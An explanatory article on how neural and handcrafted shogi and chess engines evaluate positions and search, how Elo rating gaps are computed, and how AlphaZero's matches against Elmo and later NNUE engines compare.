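# Rating gaps between neural and handcrafted game engines in shogi and other games

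## How game engines judge positions and how their strength is rated

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess, Go or shogi, the Japanese relative of chess in which a captured piece changes sides and can return to the board. For decades the strongest chess and shogi engines judged positions by features that people had chosen. Since 2016, engines built on neural networks, which learn from examples how to judge a position, have overtaken the older engines in Go, shogi and chess. People usually state the margin in Elo points, a unit of playing strength borrowed from human chess. A margin of 400 points can mean different things depending on how the two engines differ and how it was measured.

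### Search and evaluation

An engine chooses a move by trying each legal move, then each reply, then the replies to those, building a tree of possible positions. If it could follow every branch to the end of the game, it would not need to judge positions, but the tree is too large. Shiba and Noda (芝 and 野田), in *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The Evolution and Front Line of Shogi AI"), multiply out the average number of legal moves over the length of an average game and get about 10^60 positions for Othello, 10^120 for chess, 10^220 for shogi and 10^360 for Go. So the engine stops after some number of moves and scores each position it has reached. Programmers call looking ahead "search" and scoring positions "evaluation". Alan Turing proposed combining the two in 1952, as Plaat (2020) recounts in *Learning to Play*.

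Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, uses a well-known bishop sacrifice to show how search and evaluation depend on each other. Before the sacrifice, material is equal and White has a little more space, so an evaluation without search gives White a small edge. Searching a few moves ahead shows that White can give up the bishop and check with a knight, after which every line ends in checkmate or a large gain of material, and these final positions are easy to evaluate. In quieter positions, the search reaches no such clear outcome, so the choice of move depends on how well the engine judges pawn structure, space or king safety. An engine can therefore make up for crude evaluation by searching fast, or for slow search by evaluating positions well.

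The classic method is alpha-beta search. For example, suppose a player has two candidate moves, each allowing three replies, and higher scores are better for that player. The replies to the first move lead to positions that score 7, 3 and 5. The opponent will pick the 3, so the first move is worth 3. The first reply the engine tries to the second move scores 2. The second move is therefore worth at most 2, so the engine can skip the other two replies without changing its choice. Skipping replies this way at every level of a large tree lets an engine look much deeper in the same time.

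Real engines combine their evaluation with many other techniques. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists those used by Stockfish, the open-source chess engine that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish tries promising moves first, because alpha-beta search saves the most work when the best move comes early. It searches unpromising moves less deeply, and it drops some branches based on assumptions that are usually but not always true, such as that passing would be worse than making a move. An opening book supplies the first moves, and precalculated tables give perfect play once six or sometimes seven pieces remain. When an engine of another design plays Stockfish, the result depends on all of these techniques as well as the evaluation.

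### How much of a handcrafted evaluation people made

In the Stockfish of that period, version 8, people chose the features. They include the value of the pieces, how freely the pieces can move, pawn structure, king safety and the possession of both bishops. Each feature φ has a weight w, set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation is the weighted sum:

value = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

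The sum is reliable only when no captures or checks are pending, so Stockfish first plays them out in a small extra search.

Shogi programmers relied far more on machine learning. The source code of the engine Bonanza became public in 2009, and most strong shogi engines of the next decade copied its evaluation, which Japanese programmers call three-piece relations. The idea dates from 2003. The evaluation is a table with an entry for each arrangement of three pieces, one of which is always a king in Bonanza's version. To judge a position, the engine looks up every such trio on the board and adds the weights. A table of one king and two other pieces has room for roughly 97 million entries, counting 81 squares for the king and 1,548 combinations of type and place for each other piece. That is too many to write by hand, so programmers used machine learning to set the weights. Kaneko and Hoki,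 whose method went into Bonanza, fitted theirs so that an alpha-beta search would choose the moves that human experts had chosen.

The term "handcrafted" is only partly accurate, because people chose the features (trios of pieces) but machines fitted the weights. The calculation is a plain sum, which limits what it can express. In *EUNN*, a short paper for the 2018 World Computer Shogi Championship, Nasu (2018) points out that an arrangement of pieces can be an advantage in one situation and useless in another, and that a linear model cannot represent this directly. Each trio has its own weight, so the table captures any interaction among those three pieces. But if the trio's value depends on a fourth piece elsewhere, the table still adds the same number of points.

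A neural network removes this restriction. It passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. A unit can therefore stay at zero until several conditions hold together, so the value of an arrangement can depend on the rest of the position. This requires more computation, and until 2018 neural networks were either too slow for alpha-beta search, which needs millions of evaluations a second, or needed special hardware.

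### NNUE: a neural network fast enough for alpha-beta search

Nasu designed NNUE, a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor. Its name is the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. Its input is a list of 125,388 yes-or-no entries, one for each combination of the player's own king on one of 81 squares and another piece in one of 1,548 states. The first layer turns this list into 256 numbers. The engine applies this layer twice, once from each player's side, and passes the resulting 512 numbers through two layers of 32 units to a single output.

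Nearly all the weights sit in the first layer, about 32 million of them against some 17,000 in the rest. Multiplying them all out for each position would be hopeless. The trick is that a move changes very few of the yes-or-no entries. Each entry owns a column of 256 weights, and the first layer's result is a fixed starting vector plus the columns of all entries that are "yes". So for a position q one move after a position p, the engine can reuse the earlier result:

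v(q) = v(p) − (columns of entries that switched off) + (columns of entries that switched on)

When a pawn moves without capturing, one entry switches off and one switches on for each side's view. The engine subtracts one column and adds one, whereas a fresh calculation would add 38, one for every piece other than the kings. A capture doubles the work. A king move takes the most work because every entry on that player's side includes the king's square, so the engine has to rebuild that half. Engines with three-piece tables already used the same shortcut on a single number, the running total, and Nasu extended it to a vector. The later layers can't be updated this way, which is why they are small. Nasu also made them calculate with 8-bit integers so that the processor can handle many at once.

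Nasu chose the size of the NNUE network so that the engine would examine about as many positions per second as with three-piece tables. If someone replaces the tables with NNUE and leaves the search unchanged, speed stays roughly equal, so any rating gap reflects the quality of the evaluation. Few comparisons between engines isolate evaluation this well. However, the paper has no experiments, so the size of the gap has to come from other sources.

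### Monte Carlo tree search and the AlphaZero method

DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in December 2017, replaced both the evaluation and the search of the older design. It evaluates positions with a large policy-value network, which gives a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the final result between loss and win (the value). It searches with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers had used since 2006. Earlier Go programs mostly judged a position by playing it out to the end with fast, semi-random moves, while AlphaZero uses the network's value.

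The search grows its tree through hundreds or thousands of short passes, called simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of visits to the position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the paper on AlphaZero's successor MuZero, gives c a value that starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N. Suppose N is 100. One move has Q = 0.55 and P = 0.4 after 50 tries, so its score is 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65. Another has Q = 0.45 and P = 0.1 after only 4 tries, so its score is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.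 The second move gets the next simulation despite its lower average, because it has been tried so few times that its bonus is larger. As its count rises, the bonus shrinks and the score depends mostly on the average.

When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the engine adds it, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value to update every average along the path. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

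Training starts from a network with random weights and repeats a loop:

1. The current network plays games against itself, with 800 simulations for each move. It picks moves in proportion to their visit counts, with some random noise so that unusual moves get a trial.
2. For each position the program stores the search's visit proportions, π, and later the final result of the game, z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
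3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's value v comes closer to z and its move probabilities p come closer to π. The quantity to make small is (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a penalty on large weights.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The loop makes progress because a search of 800 simulations usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training the network to imitate the search improves that first guess, which gives the next search a better starting point. The training uses no human games. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, or close to 2.9 billion positions. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games and another 64 training the network.

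A network of this size evaluates positions slowly. In the preprint, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. DeepMind's summary a year later gives 60,000 and 60 million.

 By either count, the preprint's or that of DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero looked at roughly a thousandth as many positions as its opponent.

Every evaluation has errors, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the network was paired with a new kind of search because that search handles them better. Alpha-beta search passes single values up the tree, so one badly wrong value can decide the move, while Monte Carlo tree search averages many values, which lets errors cancel. The argument is plausible, but NNUE is evidence that a neural network and alpha-beta search can work together once the network is fast enough.

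| Evaluation | What people chose | What the machine fitted | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 (chess) | Features such as king safety, and some weights | The remaining weights | Alpha-beta |
| Three-piece relations (shogi) | Trios of pieces as features | A weight for each trio | Alpha-beta |
| NNUE (shogi, later chess) | King-and-piece pairs as inputs, shape of the network | All weights, and through them how the pairs combine | Alpha-beta |
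| AlphaZero (chess, shogi, Go) | Shape of the network, rules of the game | All weights, for values and for moves | Monte Carlo tree search |

The gap between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 thus reflects the combined effects of a new evaluation, a new search and different hardware. The same is true of the gap between AlphaZero and Elmo, its 2017 shogi opponent, except that Elmo's evaluation, unlike Stockfish 8's, was already a machine-fitted table.

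### The Elo formula

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts a player's average score from a difference in ratings. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Turned round, the formula gives the rating gap that matches a score S:

D = 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

A score of 55% gives a ratio of 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 and a rating gap of about 35 points. At 75%, the ratio is 3 and the gap is 191 points. At 91%, the ratio is just over 10 and the gap is 402 points. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten.

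The 400 in the Elo formula was chosen for convenience. Course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) trace it to the US Chess Federation, which already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players. Elo wanted a player rated 200 points higher to score about 75%, and using 400 in the formula gives 76%.

A rating gap is calculated from the average score, which doesn't show how many games were drawn. An engine that wins 10 games out of 100 and draws 90 scores 55%, and so does one that wins 55 and loses 45. Both lead by 35 rating points. Strong chess engines draw often, so rating gaps tend to be smaller in chess than in shogi or Go, as Silver and colleagues note.

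Their preprint gives the rating formula with a natural exponential, e^(−D/400), where the usual one has a power of ten. Anyone who used it to convert the preprint's ratings would get a score of 73% for a 400-point gap instead of 91%. With a natural exponential, the constant should be about 174, as in Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*.

The natural exponential in AlphaZero's published rating formula is almost certainly a misprint for a power of ten. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, has the same natural exponential but equates a 230-point lead with a 79% chance of winning. That matches the power of ten; the natural exponential would give 64%. AlphaGo's results also fit the power of ten. Its rating was 961 points above that of the next best program,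 Crazy Stone, and it won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Under the formula as printed, a 961-point lead would mean losing about one game in twelve. The MuZero paper by Schrittwieser and colleagues, which shares many authors with the other two, uses the power of ten. AlphaZero's ratings are therefore best read as ordinary Elo points.

### Anchors and error bars

The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes nothing. To get absolute numbers, somebody has to fix the rating of at least one player, called the anchor, in advance. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) sets one of its own agents to 0. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on the video game StarCraft II, sets a reference opponent called "very hard" to 1000. A rating of 3,000 on one scale therefore has no fixed relation to 3,000 on another.

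Even on one scale, the choice of anchor can change a rating by hundreds of points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates in several ways how the same AlphaZero agent would rate on a public list of professional Go players. An estimate that goes through the Go program Pachi gives 3813, another gives 3419, and one that uses the old program GnuGo as the anchor gives 3174.

The link between engine ratings and human ratings can be weak. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues anchored their scale to Fan Hui, the European champion, at 2908. Only ten games connected him to the programs, and AlphaGo won eight. That score corresponds to a gap of about 240 points, but with so few games the uncertainty is about as large. An error there would shift all the programs' ratings up or down together and leave the gaps between them unchanged.

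With many players, a rating program fits all the ratings at once, choosing the set that best explains every result. The DeepMind papers use one called BayesElo. "Bayesian" means that the program starts from an assumption about the ratings, a prior, and lets the games correct it. BayesElo also reports a 95% interval for each rating. For a match between two engines without draws, a rough error bar is easy to work out:

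margin ≈ 340 / √(n · S · (1 − S))

where n is the number of games. After 100 games, a 55% score means 35 points plus or minus 68, so the engine in front may well be the weaker one. It takes about 390 games before the margin shrinks to 35. Draws narrow the margin, since they make results less erratic. It covers luck in the games and nothing else: an unsuitable anchor or unequal hardware does not show up in it.

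Rating gaps estimated from win rates become unstable near 100%. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games, which gives a gap of 1,077 points if its opponents are treated as a single player. One more loss would have reduced the gap to 957, and no losses would have made it infinite. *AlphaStar Unplugged* recommends adding new reference opponents when an agent beats all the existing ones.

A prior keeps the rating gap finite after a perfect score, but it also largely determines the gap's size. If the program adds one imaginary draw to a perfect score, a 100–0 record becomes a gap of 921 points and a 1,000–0 record becomes 1,320, although both records may come from the same pair of engines. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) used a prior that worked roughly as if every strong model had drawn at least one game against each opponent. Compared with BayesElo, this rated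 the strongest models too low and the weakest too high. The two methods ranked the players in nearly the same order but produced different gaps between them.

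## AlphaZero against Elmo in shogi, 2017 and 2018

In May 2017, the engine Elmo won the 27th World Computer Shogi Championship in a field of 50. A version of Ponanza, the champion of the two previous years, came second. Elmo's creator, Makoto Takizawa, wrote only its evaluation function and opening book. Its search comes from YaneuraOu, a free alpha-beta program by Motohiro Isozaki. The evaluation function is a table of three-piece relations that also takes account of whose turn it is.

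Later that year, DeepMind tested AlphaZero in shogi against the championship version of Elmo. AlphaZero won about nine games in ten, both in the first match of 100 games and in a match of 1,000 games published a year later. Both scores correspond to a rating gap of roughly 400 points. Shogi programmers objected to the conditions of the first match, and some of their objections no longer applied to the second.

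### The 2017 match

Silver and colleagues gave each engine one minute per move, with no searching during the opponent's turn. Elmo ran on 64 processor threads with 1 GB of memory for its hash table, where an alpha-beta engine stores positions it has already searched so that it can reuse the result when a different order of moves leads to the same position. AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The 5,000 TPUs that generated its training games were not used in the match.

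AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8. It lost five games as white and three as black, the side that moves first in shogi. With draws counted as half, its score was 91%, and the Elo formula turns this into a gap:

D = 400 · log₁₀(0.91 / 0.09) = 402 points

Each game scores 1, ½ or 0, and the average squared score is 0.90 · 1 + 0.02 · ¼ = 0.905. Subtracting the square of the average score, 0.91² = 0.8281, gives a variance of 0.0769 per game. Over 100 games, the standard error of the average score is √(0.0769/100), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 85.6% to 96.4%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 310 to 570 Elo points.

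The interval is lopsided because the formula converts the same difference in score into more rating points near 100%. It is also somewhat too high because the calculation uses the same standard error at both ends, although an engine that really scored 96% would have less variable results than one that scored 86%. Wilson's interval, a standard correction for scores near 0 or 100%, runs from about 84% to 95%, or from 285 to 520 points. The match result therefore rules out a gap of 200 points but barely distinguishes a gap of 300 from one of 500.

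Both intervals assume that the 100 games were independent. Every game started from the same position, and two engines that tend to repeat their choices can play much the same opening many times. If they did, the match contained less information than 100 independent games, and the intervals are too narrow.

### The rating from one-second games

The preprint also graphs AlphaZero's rating during training. AlphaZero passed Elmo's rating in less than two hours, after 110,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The version that played the match had completed all the steps, which took 12 hours and 24 million games of self-play.

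Isozaki, who wrote YaneuraOu, pointed out that AlphaZero's rating curve stopped rising at most 100 to 200 points above Elmo, less than half the gap implied by the match. Luck can't explain the difference, because an engine that leads by 200 points should score 76%, and would score 91% or better in far fewer than one in a thousand 100-game matches.

The main reason for AlphaZero's larger lead in the match is probably thinking time. The ratings on the curve come from a tournament played at one second per move, while the match allowed one minute. At the speeds Silver and colleagues report for shogi, AlphaZero examined about 40,000 positions per move in the tournament and 2.4 million in the match, while Elmo examined about 35 million and 2.1 billion. Both engines play better with more time, but AlphaZero improved faster than Elmo in the preprint's tests. A lead of 100 to 200 points at one second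 and 400 points at one minute fits that pattern.

The opponents differed too, since AlphaZero faced only Elmo in the match, while in the tournament successive versions of AlphaZero also played one another. The rating program fitted all the results together, so the final version's rating depends partly on how it did against earlier versions and how those did against Elmo. This indirect comparison is accurate only if beating an older AlphaZero translates into beating Elmo at the rate the formula predicts.

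Silver and colleagues anchored the tournament rating scale by setting Elmo to a publicly available rating, which affects comparisons between AlphaZero and other engines on public lists. In *The Stockfish of shogi*, a 2020 thread on the TalkChess forum, one poster made such a comparison and concluded that a free engine of that time was about level with the AlphaZero of 2017. The comparison assumes that a rating from DeepMind's games, played at one second per move, is equivalent to one from the public list, which has its own time limits and hardware.

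### Objections to the match

Two days after the preprint appeared, uuunuuun, a blogger who maintains a rating list of free shogi engines, published an English-language critique, *Some concerns on the matching conditions between AlphaZero and Shogi engine* (2017). Shogi observers thought that Elmo had too little hash memory, that the resignation and entering-king settings might be wrong for shogi, and that newer engines had already made Elmo obsolete.

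The arithmetic supports the complaint about memory. Elmo searched about 2.1 billion positions in one minute, so one gigabyte gave it about half a byte per position, and storing even a move and a score takes several bytes. Elmo must have overwritten most of its table during a single move, so it would often have had to search the same position again. It is harder to say how many rating points Elmo lost as a result, because an engine can keep the most useful entries and discard the rest.

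Most shogi pieces attack mainly forwards, so a king that reaches the far side of the board is very hard to checkmate. Under the entering-king rule used in computer tournaments, a player whose king gets there can claim a win if the player has enough other pieces that count towards the claim. Silver and colleagues switched this rule off in Elmo, so Elmo could not claim such wins or plan for them.

The number of draws gives some idea of how much the setting hurt Elmo's score. In AlphaZero's shogi, a game that went on too long counted as a draw, and a game with both kings safe in each other's territory would normally be very long. The match had only two draws. If Elmo had won both, AlphaZero's score would have been 90% and the gap 382 points instead of 402. The setting could have hurt Elmo's score more only if Elmo missed a chance to claim a win and then lost, or steered away from positions it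 should have sought.

Elmo resigned once it had evaluated its position as nine pawns down for ten moves in a row, while AlphaZero resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at 5%. Captured pieces return to play in shogi, so material counts for less than in chess, and a side that is far behind may still have an attack. Some of Elmo's resignations may therefore have been premature. But to change the result much, Elmo would have had to save many of these games against an opponent that was beating it nine times in ten.

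Other criticisms came from the chess world but also applied to shogi. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported an analysis by Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, who thought the comparison unfair because AlphaZero had far more processing power than its opponents. Camacho Collados also objected to the fixed minute per move. Stockfish's programmers had put much work into deciding when to spend extra time on a critical position, and that work is useless under a fixed limit. The limit affected Elmo too, since shogi championships normally give each engine a stock of time to divide among its moves.

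The preprint also contains only ten complete games, all of them chess games that AlphaZero won. Nobody outside DeepMind could study the eight shogi games that AlphaZero lost, or run the program to look for more losses.

### The 2018 match

In December 2018, *Science* published *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in which Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new match against Elmo under conditions much closer to those of a tournament. Matches from the normal starting position consisted of 1,000 games, according to the paper's supplement, as quoted in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019).

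| | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Elmo's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Elmo's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Elmo | 35 million | 25 million |
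| Games won by AlphaZero | 90% | 91.2% |
| Rating gap | 402 points | At least 406 points |

AlphaZero won 91.2% of the games in the second match. If Elmo won the rest, the rating gap is 400 · log₁₀(0.912/0.088), or 406 points, with a 95% interval from about 370 to 450. Any draws would raise the gap slightly. If 2% of the games were drawn, as in the first match, AlphaZero's score would be 92.2% and the gap 429 points. The estimated gap is about the same as in the first match, but its error bar is about a third as wide.

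The 2017 settings may still have hurt Elmo, despite this agreement. In 2018 Elmo had 32 times as much memory and could divide its time freely, which should have narrowed the gap. But both engines also had longer to think, averaging more than three minutes a move in a game of 60 moves a side, and extra time had helped AlphaZero more than Elmo in the earlier tests. AlphaZero also ran faster than before, and Elmo ran more slowly. The better settings may have helped Elmo about as much as the extra time and the change in speed helped AlphaZero.

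Silver and colleagues also played a match at the time control of the 2017 world championship, 10 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Over 60 moves, this allows about 20 seconds per move, a third of the time in the first match. AlphaZero again won by a wide margin, so its lead did not depend on very long games.

The gap depended heavily on who moved first. AlphaZero won 98.2% of its games as black, the side that moves first. If it played half the match with each colour, it must have won 84.2% as white. Counting all other games as losses, the gap was about 695 points when AlphaZero moved first and 290 when Elmo did. The higher figure is imprecise because AlphaZero failed to win only nine games as black. The two figures average 493 points, while pooling all the games before using the formula gives 406. A single rating gap for a game with a large first-move advantage depends on which method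 is used, and here the methods differ by almost 90 points.

### Hardware and thinking time

The two programs could not run on equal hardware, because Elmo can't use TPUs and AlphaZero's network is designed for TPUs or graphics processors. Silver and colleagues therefore ran each program on the kind of machine it was built for. They estimated that one of the TPUs was about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. AlphaZero's machine was thus comparable to a workstation with four expensive graphics cards. It had much more computing power than Elmo's machine, but far less than the supercomputer some critics had imagined.

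In a more informative set of games, Silver and colleagues cut AlphaZero's thinking time but left Elmo's at three hours plus 15 seconds a move. At a hundredth of Elmo's time, AlphaZero had 108 seconds plus 0.15 seconds a move, and it examined about one position for every 40,000 that Elmo examined. It still won 46% of the games. If it lost the rest, it was 28 rating points behind Elmo; if a few were draws, the engines were close to level.

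Cutting AlphaZero's thinking time a hundredfold lowered its rating by about 430 points, an average of 65 for each halving. Less time has much the same effect as a slower machine, so Elmo would have caught up only if AlphaZero's hardware had been about 100 times slower. A modest hardware advantage is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaZero's lead. However, AlphaZero might not have won on Elmo's own machine, because ordinary processors run a large policy-value network very slowly and might well have slowed it by a factor of 100.

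### Which objections remained

The 2018 match directly addressed the complaints about memory and fixed time per move. It probably also resolved the complaint about the entering-king rule, because Elmo ran with a tournament build of YaneuraOu under the 2017 championship conditions.

DeepMind also released more games with its online announcement of the paper *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018). Readers could download 100 games between AlphaZero and Elmo, along with ten chosen by Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles. Shogi players could now judge the quality of play for themselves, but they still could not test AlphaZero against engines or settings of their own choice because DeepMind never released the program.

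The experiments only partly addressed the effect of opening books. A book lets an engine play prepared moves and save its time for later, and Takizawa had made one for Elmo. The preprint lists no book among Elmo's settings. In 2018, Silver and colleagues added a match against an engine with a strong opening book, but it was a chess match against a version of Stockfish. In shogi, they played additional matches from common human openings, with 200 games for each colour from every opening. These matches tested whether AlphaZero depended on a few favourite openings, but not how well Elmo could have done with a book. A book based on human games might have been of limited use against AlphaZero, which often chose one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, deviating from it on the first move.

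The objection most relevant to the size of the gap was Elmo's age. In November 2017, a month before the preprint, Elmo entered the Shogi Denō Tournament and finished outside the top five. Heisei Shogi Gassen Ponpoko won, followed by Shotgun, Ponanza, Yomita and Qhapaq. A tournament has too few games to measure rating gaps, and a strong engine can place low by chance. But five engines finished ahead of Elmo six months after its championship, so others had probably begun to overtake it. In that case, AlphaZero's lead over the best shogi engine of December 2017 was smaller than its 400-point lead over Elmo.

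Silver and colleagues addressed this by matching AlphaZero against a second shogi engine, Aperyqhapaq, at the full time control. Aperyqhapaq's evaluation files come from the same project as Qhapaq, which took fifth place in November. AlphaZero won this match by a wide margin too. However, neither Elmo nor Aperyqhapaq had won the most recent major tournament when the preprint appeared. Isozaki thought the lead on AlphaZero's training curve was small enough that Elmo and other shogi engines could close it within one or two years.

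## Shogi engines from 2018 to 2026

Less than five months after the AlphaZero preprint, Yu Nasu introduced NNUE, a new evaluation function that shogi engines could use to close the gap. By January 2020, at least one expert thought a free engine running on an ordinary processor was as strong as AlphaZero.

### How NNUE displaced the three-piece tables

Shogi programs used neural networks before Nasu did. Akira Takeuchi's Shueso was the first championship entry to use one, in 2008, according to slides by Takenobu Takizawa of Waseda University (2021), who regularly surveys the championship. (Elmo's author is a different Takizawa, Makoto.) Shueso changed the value of each piece according to how safe the two kings were, which a plain sum cannot do. After large networks succeeded in Go, other programmers tried them in shogi on graphics cards. In March 2018 Nasu knew of no shogi program with a large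 network that could match the top engines, except AlphaZero on its special hardware.

Nasu's own engine, "the end of genesis T.N.K.evolution turbo type D", entered the world championship in May 2018 but did not reach the top three. Hefeweizen won, ahead of PAL and Apery. Nasu's engine was the first in shogi with NNUE, so Hefeweizen almost certainly still used three-piece tables.

After that, NNUE spread quickly, mainly because shogi programmers share their code. Nasu had built it on YaneuraOu and promised to publish the source. In *コンピュータ将棋の現状 2021 春* ("The State of Computer Shogi, Spring 2021"), Takizawa (2021) estimated that 35 of that year's 53 championship entrants relied on other people's code or data. An improvement to the shared code could therefore reach most of the field by the next championship.

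According to the Chessprogramming wiki, YaneuraOu won the 2019 championship with an NNUE evaluation by Nasu. Kristallweizen, which had also switched to NNUE, came second, and Nasu's team, Tanu-king, came third. The pandemic forced the organisers to replace the 2020 championship with an online tournament, which Suisho won, also with NNUE. That summer, in YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE*, a guide for chess programmers, Isozaki described NNUE as the mainstream evaluation in shogi. Programmers had by then tried a first layer of half the size and inputs that include the squares each piece attacks, but many strong engines still used the network from Nasu's paper unchanged.

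It is harder to establish how many rating points NNUE added. Nasu published no experiments and referred readers to the championship result, which covers far too few games to measure a gap. In YaneuraOu's *3 technologies in shogi AI that could be used for chess AI* (2020), Isozaki recalled predicting that NNUE would make the chess engine Stockfish 100 to 200 points stronger, and wrote that the prediction had come true. He presumably based it on what he had seen in shogi. But the gain in shogi may have been different, because NNUE replaced handwritten features in Stockfish and tables of millions of machine-fitted weights in shogi engines.

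In early 2020 a leading NNUE engine was about 400 points stronger than the 2017 version of Elmo. That gap is a rough upper limit on the gain from NNUE itself. Engines also got better search, more training games and better settings in those years, so NNUE's share was probably well below 400 points.

Shogi engines had improved much more when machine-fitted evaluations replaced handwritten ones. Fabian Fichter's Fairy-Stockfish, a program for many chess variants, provides a rough estimate of that improvement. It plays shogi with Stockfish's search and an evaluation he adapted from crazyhouse, a form of chess in which captured pieces return to the board. Fichter guessed that it played like a strong amateur, and put engines with the same kind of search and a learned shogi evaluation about 1,500 points higher. He also thought that its slow, general-purpose code lowered its rating by about 200 points.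 He had spent little time tuning the program for shogi, so a specialist could have narrowed the gap, but probably not to the few hundred points that separated the best engines from one another.

### The estimate that NNUE engines had caught AlphaZero

Larry Kaufman, the top-rated shogi player in the United States and a developer of the chess engine Komodo, started the forum thread *The Stockfish of shogi* in January 2020. He had been trying Dolphin, a free engine, with an evaluation file called Kristallweizen-kai. He wrote that it was about equal to AlphaZero, judging by its games against Elmo. Its rating was about a thousand points above the best human's. Kaufman had beaten former world champions who gave him a rook handicap, but against Dolphin he needed a rook and a bishop to have decent chances, even with three times as much thinking time as the engine.

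In March, Adam Hirst compared the engine's rating with AlphaZero's in *The Stockfish of shogi*. A public rating list kept by the developer of Qhapaq gave one version of the engine, dolphin1/orqha1018, a rating of 4393. Hirst read AlphaZero's rating off the graph in DeepMind's preprint as about 4400.

The closeness of Dolphin's 4393 to AlphaZero's 4400 is very weak evidence that the two engines were equally strong. Another poster found AlphaZero rated 4666 and MuZero 4646 in the data file DeepMind published with its MuZero paper. If AlphaZero's rating is 4666, Dolphin would be 273 points behind it instead of 7. DeepMind rated AlphaZero from separate sets of games in its two papers, and neither set included Dolphin.

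Kaufman's version of the argument is sounder because it uses only rating gaps. AlphaZero led Elmo by about 400 points. Dolphin led Elmo by about the same margin. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves roughly zero:

(Dolphin − Elmo) − (AlphaZero − Elmo) ≈ 400 − 400 = 0

Dolphin could not play AlphaZero because DeepMind did not release the program, so the two engines can be compared only through their results against Elmo. This comparison holds only if beating Elmo by a given margin indicates the same strength in both engines. That is doubtful because Dolphin and Elmo both use a search descended from Stockfish's, while AlphaZero searches differently.

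Kaufman did not say how many games his judgement was based on. If Dolphin had scored 91% in 100 games, its lead over Elmo would be uncertain by about 115 rating points either way. Adding the smaller uncertainty from DeepMind's 1,000-game match raises the margin to about 120 points. Even a careful 100-game test therefore could not have distinguished an engine as strong as AlphaZero from one 100 points weaker.

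AlphaZero's lead over Elmo also depended on thinking time. It was 100 to 200 rating points at one second per move and grew to about 400 at a minute or more. An engine that led Elmo by 400 points at every speed would therefore have been well ahead of AlphaZero in very fast games and level with it in slow ones.

Several posters thought the comparison favored AlphaZero too much because it ran on four TPUs. One argued that an engine that did equally well on much weaker hardware must be stronger. Kaufman suspected that the list's figure for Dolphin came from a modest machine and that a $10,000 computer would lift it well above AlphaZero. Such a correction would be fair if the comparison rested on the numbers 4393 and 4400, but it is mostly wrong for the comparison through Elmo. If Dolphin and Elmo ran on similar machines when Dolphin took its 400-point lead, running both on the 44 cores that Elmo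 had in DeepMind's match would improve both engines and leave the gap about the same. The estimate then puts Dolphin on 44 cores level with AlphaZero on four TPUs, and Dolphin would have needed a machine considerably faster than Elmo's to be ahead.

The best free shogi engines seem to have been within a hundred or two hundred rating points of the 2017 AlphaZero by early 2020. This fits Isozaki's forecast and would mean AlphaZero's lead in shogi lasted a little over two years.

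Kaufman also wrote that Dolphin was far stronger than all the "NN shogi engines" then under test, and inferred that its strength must come from search. Fichter agreed that Dolphin's evaluation files were not deep neural networks. But the Kristallweizen line had already moved to NNUE, so Dolphin was a neural engine too. Kaufman was comparing an engine that used a small network in alpha-beta search with engines that used large networks in Monte Carlo tree search.

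### dlshogi and the large networks

Tadao Yamaoka's dlshogi, which he began as a shogi program modelled on AlphaZero, is the best known of the large-network engines. Shiba and Noda describe a typical network for such engines. It receives the position as 104 black-and-white images, each the size of the board. One image marks the squares that hold a player's pawns, for example, and others record captured pieces. The network assigns probabilities to moves, which it labels by the square where the piece lands and one of 27 types: ten directions of movement, the same ten with promotion, and seven kinds of piece to drop. With 81 squares, that makes 2,187 outputs.

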